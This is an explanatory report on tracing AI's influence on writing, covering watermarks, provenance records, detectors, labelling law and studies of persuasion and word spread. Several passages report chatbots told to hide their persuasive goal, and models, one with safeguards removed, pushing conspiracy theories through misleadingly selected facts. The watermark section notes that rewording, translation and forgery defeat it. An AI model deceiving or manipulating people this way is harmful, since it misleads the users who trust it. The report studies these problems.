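Telling people an AI's purpose can make it less persuasive, even though telling them it is an AI does not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Warning them that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28% and made them argue back more, which fits Tomaino's explanation.

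Such warnings do not always work. Warnings about bias failed in the co-writing experiment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that people trusted a chatbot less after a warning that it tended to flatter its users, but its advice influenced them about as much as it did without the warning. A warning may need to be specific. DiGiuseppe and Robison also warned some people that AI models can be biased, without saying in which direction, and this protected them significantly less than the partisan warning did.

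With even a plain label, readers don't have to guess who wrote a text. Labels can also help people assign responsibility, but probably only if they include more than the fact that AI was used. People who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The AI label alone had no such effect.

A labelled copy of a text is good evidence of what its reader was told about the source, and much better evidence than the reader's memory of the label. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of people with the AI label remembered it, but 29.5% of people without a label also thought they had seen one. If an investigator questioned 100 people, of whom 10 had seen a label, then at those rates about 10 would remember it correctly and another 27 would falsely remember one. Only about a quarter of the people who reported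 a label would have seen one.

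## Can watermarks, provenance records and detectors show where a text came from?

Investigators can often trace a long passage copied unchanged from a chatbot if the chatbot's company marked the text or kept a record of it. Short or edited passages are much harder to trace. People can copy text without its visible label, so investigators look for patterns in the words, data attached to the file, or records stored elsewhere. This evidence can help show where a text came from, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

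### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to hide a pattern in a model's word choices. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary that typically has 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark adds four steps:

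1. The program puts the preceding token through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token.
2. This number starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The share of green tokens is called γ (gamma).
3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ (delta), to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token using the adjusted scores, and the process starts again with a new split.

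Suppose the model has written "teachers" and gives "drop" and "skip" the same probability of coming next. If "drop" is green and "skip" is red, a bonus of 2 makes "drop" e², or about 7.4, times as likely, so the model picks it over "skip" 88% of the time. The bonus matters much less when only one word fits. If the model gives "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack", that probability falls only to 93% even when "Obama" is red and every alternative is green. The watermark therefore builds up mainly in passages where several words could plausibly come next.

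To check a text, someone who knows the hash function and the random number generator recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. They don't need the model. In text that somebody wrote without knowing the lists, the share of green tokens should be close to γ. The checker measures how far the count exceeds this:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens and T is the number of tokens checked. The numerator is how far G exceeds the count expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count in unmarked text.

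In a 200-word passage with γ = 0.5, counting each word as one token, chance would give about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If 140 words are green, z = 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score this high less than once in 100 million times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. A 200-word passage needs at least 129 green words to exceed that threshold.

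Suppose someone rewords the passage and only 120 green words remain. The score falls to 20 ÷ 7.1, or about 2.8, and the checker no longer reports a watermark. Only about 1 in 400 unmarked passages would score that high, but a newspaper that checked thousands of letters would regularly get such scores from unmarked ones, which is why the threshold is higher. A score below 4 is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text.

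Length greatly affects the score. A 500-word passage that is also 60% green scores about 4.5, because the excess of green words grows faster with length than the standard deviation does. Mixing in other text lowers the score. If the resident pasted a 100-word paragraph with 75 green words into a 400-word letter and wrote the rest herself, the whole letter would score about 2.5, while the paragraph alone would score 5. An investigator should therefore check both the whole letter and any suspicious paragraphs separately.

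In tests on 200-token passages from a small model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 green tokens and detected 98.4% of the passages. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, such as text the model had memorized from its training data. Repetition can also cause false alarms. With this method, "Obama" after "Barack" is always green or always red, so a person who writes the name many times could produce an excess of green tokens by accident. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes versions in which several preceding tokens determine the split, and uses the same formula to check them.

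### Google's SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Nature*) describes SynthID-Text, a watermark Google used for its Gemini chatbot. This watermark also generates random numbers from the preceding text, using the last four tokens and a secret key. But it picks each word through a knockout tournament among candidates, which the paper calls tournament sampling, instead of adding a bonus to some words.

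In a tournament with three rounds, the program draws eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. Random functions give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for every round. In each round, the program pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair with the higher score for that round, settling ties at random. This leaves four candidates, then two, then one, which the model writes. Most of the experiments in the paper used 30 rounds.

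A single round with two candidates shows why this leaves the model's overall word probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model would choose "drop" 60% of the time and "skip" 40%.

| Random scores | How often this happens | How often "drop" wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Drop" 1, "skip" 0 | 25% | 84%, unless both candidates are "skip" |
| "Drop" 0, "skip" 1 | 25% | 36%, only if both candidates are "drop" |
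| Equal | 50% | 60% |

On average, "drop" still wins 60% of the time. But the winning word has a score of 1 62% of the time, compared with 50% for words chosen without the tournament. Someone with the key can detect this excess by averaging the scores over the whole text. A green-list watermark also leaves an excess, but by shifting the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse.

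To test whether users would notice its watermark, Google took a random sample of Gemini queries and sent half to a watermarked version of the model and half to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up share of ratings differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down share by 0.02%, and both differences could easily be due to chance. This is strong evidence that the watermark did not make Gemini's answers worse. The experiment did not follow the answers into the emails, essays and letters that people made from them, so it provides no evidence about tracing.

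Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately, on text from smaller open models. Detection worked better on longer text and worse when the next word was predictable. They note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, which leaves fewer choices in which to hide a watermark. Results from the small models of 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate how well detection works on current models. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind says the method can work on as few as three sentences but becomes more accurate on longer texts.

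Rewording and translation weaken watermarks, because they replace the words that contain the pattern. People can also forge a watermark, so a high score does not prove that a particular company's model wrote a text. The developer of an open-weight model cannot ensure that the model's output has a watermark, because whoever downloads and runs the model controls how it picks its words.

### Which companies watermark text?

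Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced text watermarking for Gemini, and Google has used SynthID-Text in the Gemini app and website since that year. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the provider section of an EU code of practice, which requires them to watermark longer texts. The list does not include xAI or DeepSeek, whose models were used in the experiments on persuasion and co-writing.

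A signed promise doesn't establish that any given reply contains a watermark. Chatbots already on the EU market legally had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their text, so a letter from last spring may come from a chatbot that marks its text now but didn't then. An investigator needs to know which model produced a text, and when, before treating a missing watermark as evidence.

### Signed provenance records

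A provenance record is stored information on how a text was made and by which tool. The EU code requires providers to attach one, as digitally signed metadata, to files that can hold it. The code does not name a technology, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA meets the criteria. C2PA is an open standard developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

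When a program creates a file under this standard, it writes a statement about the file, for example that an AI system generated the content. It then calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes if even one comma changes, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since.

A signed provenance record can be much more informative than a watermark. *The transparency of AI-generated content* (Lomba and Sequeira Roldão, 2026) reports that the code encourages companies to include the name of the AI system, the model version, the time, and the kind of operation the system performed. The record could therefore distinguish a document that a model wrote from one that it only translated. It is also as reliable for short texts as for long ones, because it doesn't depend on counting words.

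Its weakness is that the record is attached to the file. The law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the code separates "containerised" text, such as a PDF, a Word document or an HTML file, from free-form text, such as a reply in a chat window, which is only a sequence of characters and has nowhere to put a record. If the resident saved the chatbot's answer as a PDF and emailed it to the newspaper, the record could travel with the file. If she copied one paragraph from the PDF into her letter, the record would stay behind in the PDF. A missing record is little evidence of where a text came from, since most documents that people write themselves don't have one either.

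### Searching the provider's logs

A company can also store everything its model writes and compare a disputed text with the stored answers. This doesn't require changing the model's words, and unlike a watermark, it can lead an investigator to a particular conversation with a date and an account. For the resident's letter, that conversation would be direct evidence that the chatbot had given her the argument.

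Dathathri and colleagues point out that checking a text against logs requires storing all of a model's interactions, which threatens users' privacy, and that companies have to coordinate. If an investigator doesn't know which chatbot a resident used, every company has to search its own logs. Text from a model running on the resident's own computer would not be in any of them. The EU code treats logging as an optional addition. Lomba and Sequeira Roldão say that logging suits text better than images but does not meet the legal requirements on its own.

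A search for identical wording produces few accidental matches if the passage is long, but it misses reworded passages. Searching for similar meaning can find those, but it will also find many conversations unrelated to the letter, because thousands of people may have asked a chatbot about school tests and received the same argument about neglected subjects. A match in meaning is useful mainly when the investigator already has a reason to look at one person's account, and even then it doesn't show that the person got the idea from the chatbot.

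A simpler option for researchers is to ask participants for their own saved chats. This avoids searching strangers' conversations, but it works only if participants agree to share their chats and haven't deleted the relevant ones.

### Tools that record how a text was written

Some writing tools record what the AI contributed. Zindulka and colleagues describe HaLLMark, a system by Hoque and colleagues that lets writers keep a record of their prompts and the AI's contributions as they write. Another system, IdeationWeb, shows human and AI ideas in different colours in a diagram similar to a mind map.

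HaLLMark was designed with accountability, ownership and the policies of organisations such as publishers in mind. The experiment on source memory adds another reason to keep records of AI use, because participants often claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own after a week. A record made at the time is far better evidence than an author's later recollection. Courts may ask lawyers to specify which parts of a document an AI generated, sometimes months after they filed it, and journals may require authors to disclose AI use in manuscripts that they drafted before the rule existed.

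A writing tool's edit history is also the best of these records for following an idea through several drafts. If the resident had written her letter in a tool that keeps one, an investigator could see where the chatbot's argument entered the draft, when she deleted its wording, and what she wrote instead. But the history covers only what happened inside the tool. If she had read the argument on her phone that morning and then typed the letter without help, the history would show a letter written entirely by her. The writer also decides whether to use the tool and whether to hand over the record, so it is more useful for helping honest writers show how they worked than for catching dishonest ones.

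### Detectors and false accusations

A detector estimates from the text alone whether an AI wrote it. Developers usually train it on examples of human and AI writing, and it learns which features distinguish them, such as how predictable the words are. Its main advantage over the other tools is that it needs no cooperation from the company that made the model, so people can use it on text from unmarked and open-weight models.

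Detectors rely on differences between human and machine writing that nobody designed to be reliable evidence. Dathathri and colleagues describe their performance as inconsistent. Detectors do poorly on kinds of text and languages missing from their training data, and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. Developers also have to keep retraining them, because the differences may shrink as models improve. Short texts are especially difficult because they contain little evidence of either kind of writing.

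Even a good detector will wrongly flag many human-written texts when AI text is rare. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 letters with a detector that correctly flags 95% of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| Share of letters written by AI | AI letters flagged | Human letters flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
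| 2% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 100 | 91% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. The share of flags that are wrong rises because there are fewer AI letters to find and more human letters to flag by mistake. If 2% of letters come from an AI, a flagged letter has a 66% chance of being one of them. An editor who knows only that the detector is "99% accurate on human text" might think the chance is 99%.

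Dathathri and colleagues used a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-flag rate as targets for their watermark checker, which could decline to judge uncertain texts. A detector that has no watermark to look for and must judge every text may well do worse. If it caught 95% of AI letters but wrongly flagged 5% of the letters non-native speakers wrote themselves, and 2% of this group's letters came from AI, 72% of its flags in the group would be wrong. Repeated checks also make a false flag more likely. At the 1% rate, a person who writes 20 letters without AI would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

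A strong watermark does much better in the same situation. With a threshold of 4 and the detection rate from the green-list experiment, about 3% of flags would be wrong even if only 0.1% of letters came from AI. That figure applies to long, unedited passages from models that use the watermark. A detector's flag on an ordinary letter is much weaker evidence, best treated as a reason to ask for drafts or a saved chat.

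### What the law requires

The EU now has the most detailed marking rules for text, in Article 50 of its AI Act. According to the European Commission's online copy of the current wording, *Article 50*, companies that provide AI systems must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Organisations and professionals who use AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this when they publish it. They don't have to disclose it if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

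An EU amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Within Article 50, it changed only the last paragraph, on codes of practice. The two duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

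The Act does not prescribe a particular technique. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) is the official announcement). Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. For text, Orrick summarizes the code as follows:

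- Files such as PDFs and Word documents need both signed metadata and a watermark.
- Free-form text of more than 200 tokens needs a watermark, even though it is less reliable than marks in images or sound.
- Shorter text needs no mark, because current methods cannot reliably watermark it.

The 200-token threshold is roughly 150 English words. Lomba and Sequeira Roldão give it as 200 characters, or only about 35 words, but Orrick, citing the code's own glossary, gives it in tokens, which is far more plausible given the size of a watermark's signal. Many chatbot answers to simple questions are shorter than 150 words, as is a typical social media post.

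Providers that sign the code must also offer a way to check for their marks. For free-form text, they may limit access to verified experts such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers, because the results are less reliable. So the newspaper could check the resident's letter, but her neighbour might not be able to. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their checking systems work together. Until then, an investigator who doesn't know which chatbot someone used may have to try several checkers. With ten checkers that each had a 1% false alarm rate, nearly one in ten unmarked letters would set off at least one of them. If each used a threshold of z = 4, about 3 in 10,000 would.

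Even where these rules apply in full, nobody would have to label the resident's letter. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, and it exempts a newspaper that reviews the letter's substance and takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check alone would not count as review. The chatbot's provider would have to mark the answer she read, if it was long enough, but her own sentences would not contain that mark.

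California's AI Transparency Act is narrower and does not cover text. It requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden provenance information in images, video and audio, to offer users a visible label, and to provide a free checking tool. The California legislature moved the starting date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. The law helps trace a written argument mainly when the argument circulates as a video or recording.

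China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. Providers of chatbots and writing tools must generally add a visible notice to the text and put a hidden label in file metadata. People who post AI content online must also declare it. A user can ask for output without the visible notice after accepting responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months. An investigator may therefore find a log of an unlabelled text, but only for a limited time.

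### When the words change

These tools fail at different points as a text passes from person to person.

| Tool | Someone copies and pastes the text | Someone retypes it word for word | Someone retells the argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark | Survives if the passage is long enough | Survives, because the words are the same | Usually disappears |
| Signed record | Stays with the original file | Stays with the original file | Stays with the original file |
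| Provider's log | A search can find the passage | A search can find the passage | A search for the wording fails; a search by meaning finds many unrelated chats |
| Writing-tool history | Still available in the tool, but not in the copy | Still available in the tool, but not in the copy | Shows the link only if the person retold it inside the tool |
| Detector | Works as well as on the original | Works as well as on the original | Judges the new wording |

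They can also mislead readers about where an argument came from, even when they correctly show where the wording came from. Suppose the resident had thought of the argument about neglected subjects herself, then asked a chatbot to rewrite her rough draft. The finished letter might have a strong watermark even though the argument was hers. European rules exempt simple grammar correction from marking, but not rewriting that changes the style and meaning of a text. Unless a record of her draft exists, a checker could not distinguish her letter from one in which the chatbot had supplied both the argument and the wording.

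The opposite mistake, concluding that a chatbot had no influence because a person wrote the words, matters more for tracing influence. Suppose the chatbot wrote, "Under pressure to raise scores, teachers drop whatever the test leaves out." The resident's letter reads, "My son had music every Thursday until the practice papers took over." The two sentences make the same point but share almost no words. A watermark checker would find about as many green words in her sentence as expected by chance, a search of the company's logs for her wording would find nothing, and a good detector would classify the sentence as human-written. All three results would be correct, because she did write the sentence, but the argument in it would still have come from the chatbot.

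## What happens to AI arguments as people and machines pass them on?

AI arguments tend to lose their sources and qualifications when AI models pass them on, and people do not repeat everything that changed their minds. Both findings come from experiments in which researchers could read every version of a text. Outside such experiments, researchers have to infer AI influence from changes in very large collections of text, where words are much easier to track than arguments.

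### A hundred steps from model to model

In a transmission chain, each participant passes on a version of what the previous one produced, as in the game of telephone. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, built such chains from a single language model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave the model a text and told it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". They then gave the result and the same instruction to a fresh copy of the model, which had no memory of the earlier steps. After 100 such steps, they told the model to write for a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times.

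The first of their five studies used an invented 195-word news article about a city council's vote to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details from the article through later versions. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details remained, in a text of about 50 words, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared fastest, and a single step removed about half of the hedges. In the original article, a named councillor who voted against the plan argued that the budget was "likely to increase". A later version can drop both "likely" and the councillor, which makes the claim read as a plain fact.

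The chains made some texts sound less certain, though. In the second study, ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners in language that ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive. Their assertiveness scores initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 out of 10, but by the end all ten were close to 4.4. Someone who sees only the final version therefore can't tell how sure the original writer was.

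The third study used a text that attributed three views on data privacy to different groups of people and said that every approach involves trade-offs. On average, the final texts kept fewer than one of the three views, and only 59% still acknowledged the trade-offs. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some that the model had thoroughly reworded. A list of principles or "pillars" often replaced phrases like "one perspective emphasizes". This makes even the surviving views harder to trace, because a reader who sees a view listed as one of three pillars has no reason to ask who holds it.

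The fourth study tracked the arguments in texts about either new apartment buildings or a controversial speaker at a university. Each text contained two strong arguments and two weak ones. Strong arguments were ones that come readily to mind and seem relevant, such as the cost of housing. Weak ones were valid but less obvious, such as the lower emissions of denser neighbourhoods. Ghafouri and Ferrara broke each argument into eight content units, such as "affordability" and "working families", and counted how many of those units remained.

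Strong arguments kept 25% of their units and weak ones 14%, while arguments for and against each proposal kept similar shares. The advantage of strong arguments mostly disappeared when each argument was passed on alone. The argument about emissions kept 34% of its units alone but only 14% alongside the other three. A chatbot's weaker points are therefore most likely to be lost when a summary can include only some of its points, as is usual when someone asks for pros and cons. But the study used only eight arguments, too few to establish that passing arguments on together generally hurts weak ones more than strong ones.

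In the fifth study, which was about emotion, very emotional posts about a new job lost more than 3 points on a 7-point intensity scale. Anxiety and anger usually remained recognizable for all 100 steps, but the final instruction to write for a human reader removed much of both. In that step, the share of anxious posts that still came across as mainly anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and most of the others now expressed hope.

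About 200 people per study then read either the original texts or the final versions. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the final version, only 1% of whom could identify the councillor who had objected. Yet people found the final versions of the sweetener texts more credible, by 0.6 points out of 7 when the original was tentative and 0.9 points when it was assertive. They rated the final text about the speaker as much less fair to both sides, at 4.5 compared with 6.5 for the original.

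Support for the library project and for hosting the speaker hardly depended on which version people had read. The chains had a clearer effect on what readers knew and how they judged the text.

These results apply more to repeated summarizing than to other ways of passing on a text, because the model was asked for "the important parts", which meant leaving things out. Few real texts go through 100 summaries, but hedges and quotations disappeared so early that two or three might be enough to remove them. The experiments also used only one model and had no chains of people for comparison. Readers apparently saw a single final version of each text, which may not have been typical. Percentages soon vanished in most chains, but 88% of readers of the final library article knew what share of residents supported the project, so their version had probably kept that figure.

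### When people change their minds but not their posts

People, unlike a chain of models, can decide not to pass something on. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied both what people came to believe and what they would then tell others in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, and then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it.

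| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The two effects are similar in size in most rows, so the models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Instructing the model to be accurate did give the truth an advantage, because it cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by more than half. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still persuaded people by selecting true facts that misleadingly supported it. Another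 model tested, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Corrections worked well, at least straight away. After participants talked with the model without safeguards, a second chatbot rebutted the false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Everyone a model had tried to convince received a correction before leaving, so the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without one.

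In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote one mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Five language models scored each post's stance on the theory. Costello and colleagues counted a post as public speech if its writer put the chance of sharing it above 50%.

After people heard arguments against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments in favour had much less effect on posts. Support rose by about 9 points after conversations with Claude or Grok and by 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance, even though the same three models had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points.

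This is probably because people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately consider possible. Someone whose belief in a theory about the moon landing has risen from 50 to 70 may still not want friends to know. The difference between the two kinds of conversation also appeared among people whose belief had not moved in the AI's direction, so the arguments seem to have influenced what people were willing to say without first changing what they thought.

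This result means that the size of an argument's effect on belief is a poor guide to how widely people will pass it on. It also suggests that a good part of AI influence leaves no text behind. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop posting about a conspiracy theory, nobody can search for the posts that person would have written. But the result may be specific to conspiracy theories, which can embarrass the people who repeat them. The resident who wrote in a letter that tests narrow teaching didn't risk that embarrassment.

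The mock posts are also limited evidence. People wrote them for researchers within minutes of the conversation, when the AI's arguments were still fresh. Nobody published the posts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have persuaded readers. The scoring recorded which side a post took but not its reasons, so a post that repeated the chatbot's best argument against a theory would count the same as one that only said the writer no longer believed it. To learn whether people passed on the arguments, researchers would have to compare each post with the conversation before it and then show the posts to other people.

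### Estimating how much of a collection AI has shaped

Outside experiments, nobody has the original to compare with. Researchers can still estimate what share of a large collection AI has influenced, without deciding which texts those are. Suppose a word appears in 2% of texts by people and 20% of texts by AI, and that it appears in 5% of the texts in a newspaper's archive for this year. If a share α of the archive is AI text, then

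5 = 2 × (1 − α) + 20 × α

which gives α = 3/18, or about 17%. This is a mixture estimate, because it treats the archive as a mixture of two known ingredients in unknown proportions.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed the method on peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. They used reviews from before ChatGPT as the human texts, and produced the AI texts by giving a model the papers and the instructions that human reviewers receive. They then measured how often each adjective appeared in both sets and looked for the value of α that made the adjectives in recent reviews most probable. Using many words makes the result much steadier than in the example. They also tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text whose proportions they knew.

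"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimates that AI wrote or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no clear sign of such text.

The estimate depends heavily on the two reference rates, as variations on the example show.

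| Rate in human texts | Rate in AI texts | Rate observed | Estimated AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 12% | 5% | 30% |
| 3% | 20% | 5% | 12% |

The second row shows what happens if the real AI texts came from a different model or prompt than the researchers assumed. In practice, two teams that used mixture estimates on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) attributes the difference to the teams' choice of prompts and models. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later extended mixture estimation to 1,121,912 papers, and *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) applied it to consumer complaints, job postings and press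 releases.

The same arithmetic can correct for the errors of detectors that judge single texts. If a detector flags 90% of AI pages and 5% of human ones, and flags 25.4% of all pages, then the AI share is (25.4 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 24%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. They estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from close to zero before 2022.

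People may read less AI text than its share of the web suggests, because it is less common on well-connected sites. On the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Links don't measure visits, so this depends on people spending most of their time on well-connected sites. American newspapers fit the same pattern. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) estimates that about 9% of new articles contain AI text, and Visokay and colleagues note that most of these appeared in small local outlets.

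### Words that appear more often than they should

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues introduced a way to estimate AI's effect on writing without AI reference texts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). For each word, they projected how many abstracts would have contained it if earlier trends had continued, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. They found 379 words that had become much more common by 2024. The gap between the actual and projected numbers suggested that AI had affected at least about 14% of that year's biomedical abstracts.

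Common words can reveal much more about AI use than the best-known of these words. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026) reports that the use of "delve" rose by 1,500%. But if a word goes from 1 paper in 1,000 to 16 in 1,000, the increase points to AI in only 15 papers out of 1,000. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with 33% expected from the earlier trend.

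Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original method, explain why the 17-point gap underestimates the share of AI-edited abstracts. A third of these abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so they add nothing to the gap. Even if AI put the word into every abstract it edited, it could add it only to the other 67%. The share must therefore be at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%. This is the mixture formula again, with the unknown rate in AI texts set to its highest possible value, 100%.

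They then repeated the calculation with sets of marker words, counting papers that contained at least one word from a set, and used the set with the highest reliable estimate. By this measure, 68% of biomedical abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025. One edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count, so the 89% doesn't measure how much of the text AI wrote. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32% for methods sections. Arguments are more likely to appear in discussion sections, but the marker words would be the same whether a model supplied the argument or only corrected the English.

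All of these figures assume that people's own writing would have stayed on its earlier course. Researchers can test this assumption on words that chatbots don't favour. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), the trend for one group of these words predicted that 87,318 abstracts would contain them in 2024. The actual number was 89,617, a negligible difference as a share of all papers. Researchers can also run the analysis as if chatbots had arrived earlier than they did. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found a false excess of at most 2.9 percentage points in such tests on Korean abstracts.

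These checks make a general drift in vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the whole rise. They provide less support for the newest and highest estimates, which a small error can change a lot. In 2025, 95% of biomedical papers contained at least one word from a fixed set of marker words, and the estimated AI share of 68% implies that about 84% would have done so without AI. If the true figure were 88%, because scientists had picked up some of the words themselves, the estimate would drop to about 58%. The estimates also depend on which words are chosen. On the Korean abstracts, the method of Holzwarth and colleagues gave 72% for 2026, or 81% with a different way of choosing the cut-off for the word list.

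The rise extends beyond science and beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, compared news articles with continuations by GPT-4.1 and found that the model overused verbs similar to "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. In ten languages with long enough archives, AI-associated words rose more in frequency after 2022 than in earlier periods, though less than in scientific English.

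### AI-favoured words in unscripted speech

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looks for AI-favoured words in podcasts because the words in spontaneous conversation have to come from the speaker, whereas those in an article may have come straight from a chatbot. The latest version of the study covers 824,634 episodes up to April 2026. The researchers kept only episodes with at least two speakers and removed scripted ones using a classifier trained on hesitations, repetitions and similar signs.

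Researchers identified AI-favoured words by having GPT models polish texts from before ChatGPT and recording which words the models added. For each word, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of words that the models did not favour and whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. The control estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT. Thirteen to eighteen months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common than its control in science and technology podcasts, but it hadn't risen in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 increased.

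When the team repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, they found no such rise. This is good evidence against the idea that the words were already becoming fashionable and the models only reflected that trend. Use of "delve" later fell below its control, after people began to recognize it as a sign of AI and newer models used it less, while "boast" and "meticulous" stayed high. A tracer word can therefore stop tracking AI influence once people know about it, so a fall in its use doesn't mean that AI influence has declined.

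A smaller study had less clear results. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Fourteen of 20 AI-associated words became more common and six became less common, while their synonyms showed no overall change. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the 20 words partly because their use had risen sharply in writing, so any other cause of that rise might have affected speech too. Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing words from the models' edits.

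Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment that observed individual speakers picking up words from an AI, which neither podcast study could do. In the experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. Most did not know they were repeating it, like the people who forgot which ideas came from an AI. The test came only a few minutes after the game, so it does not show whether the habit lasts.

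### A word is not yet an argument

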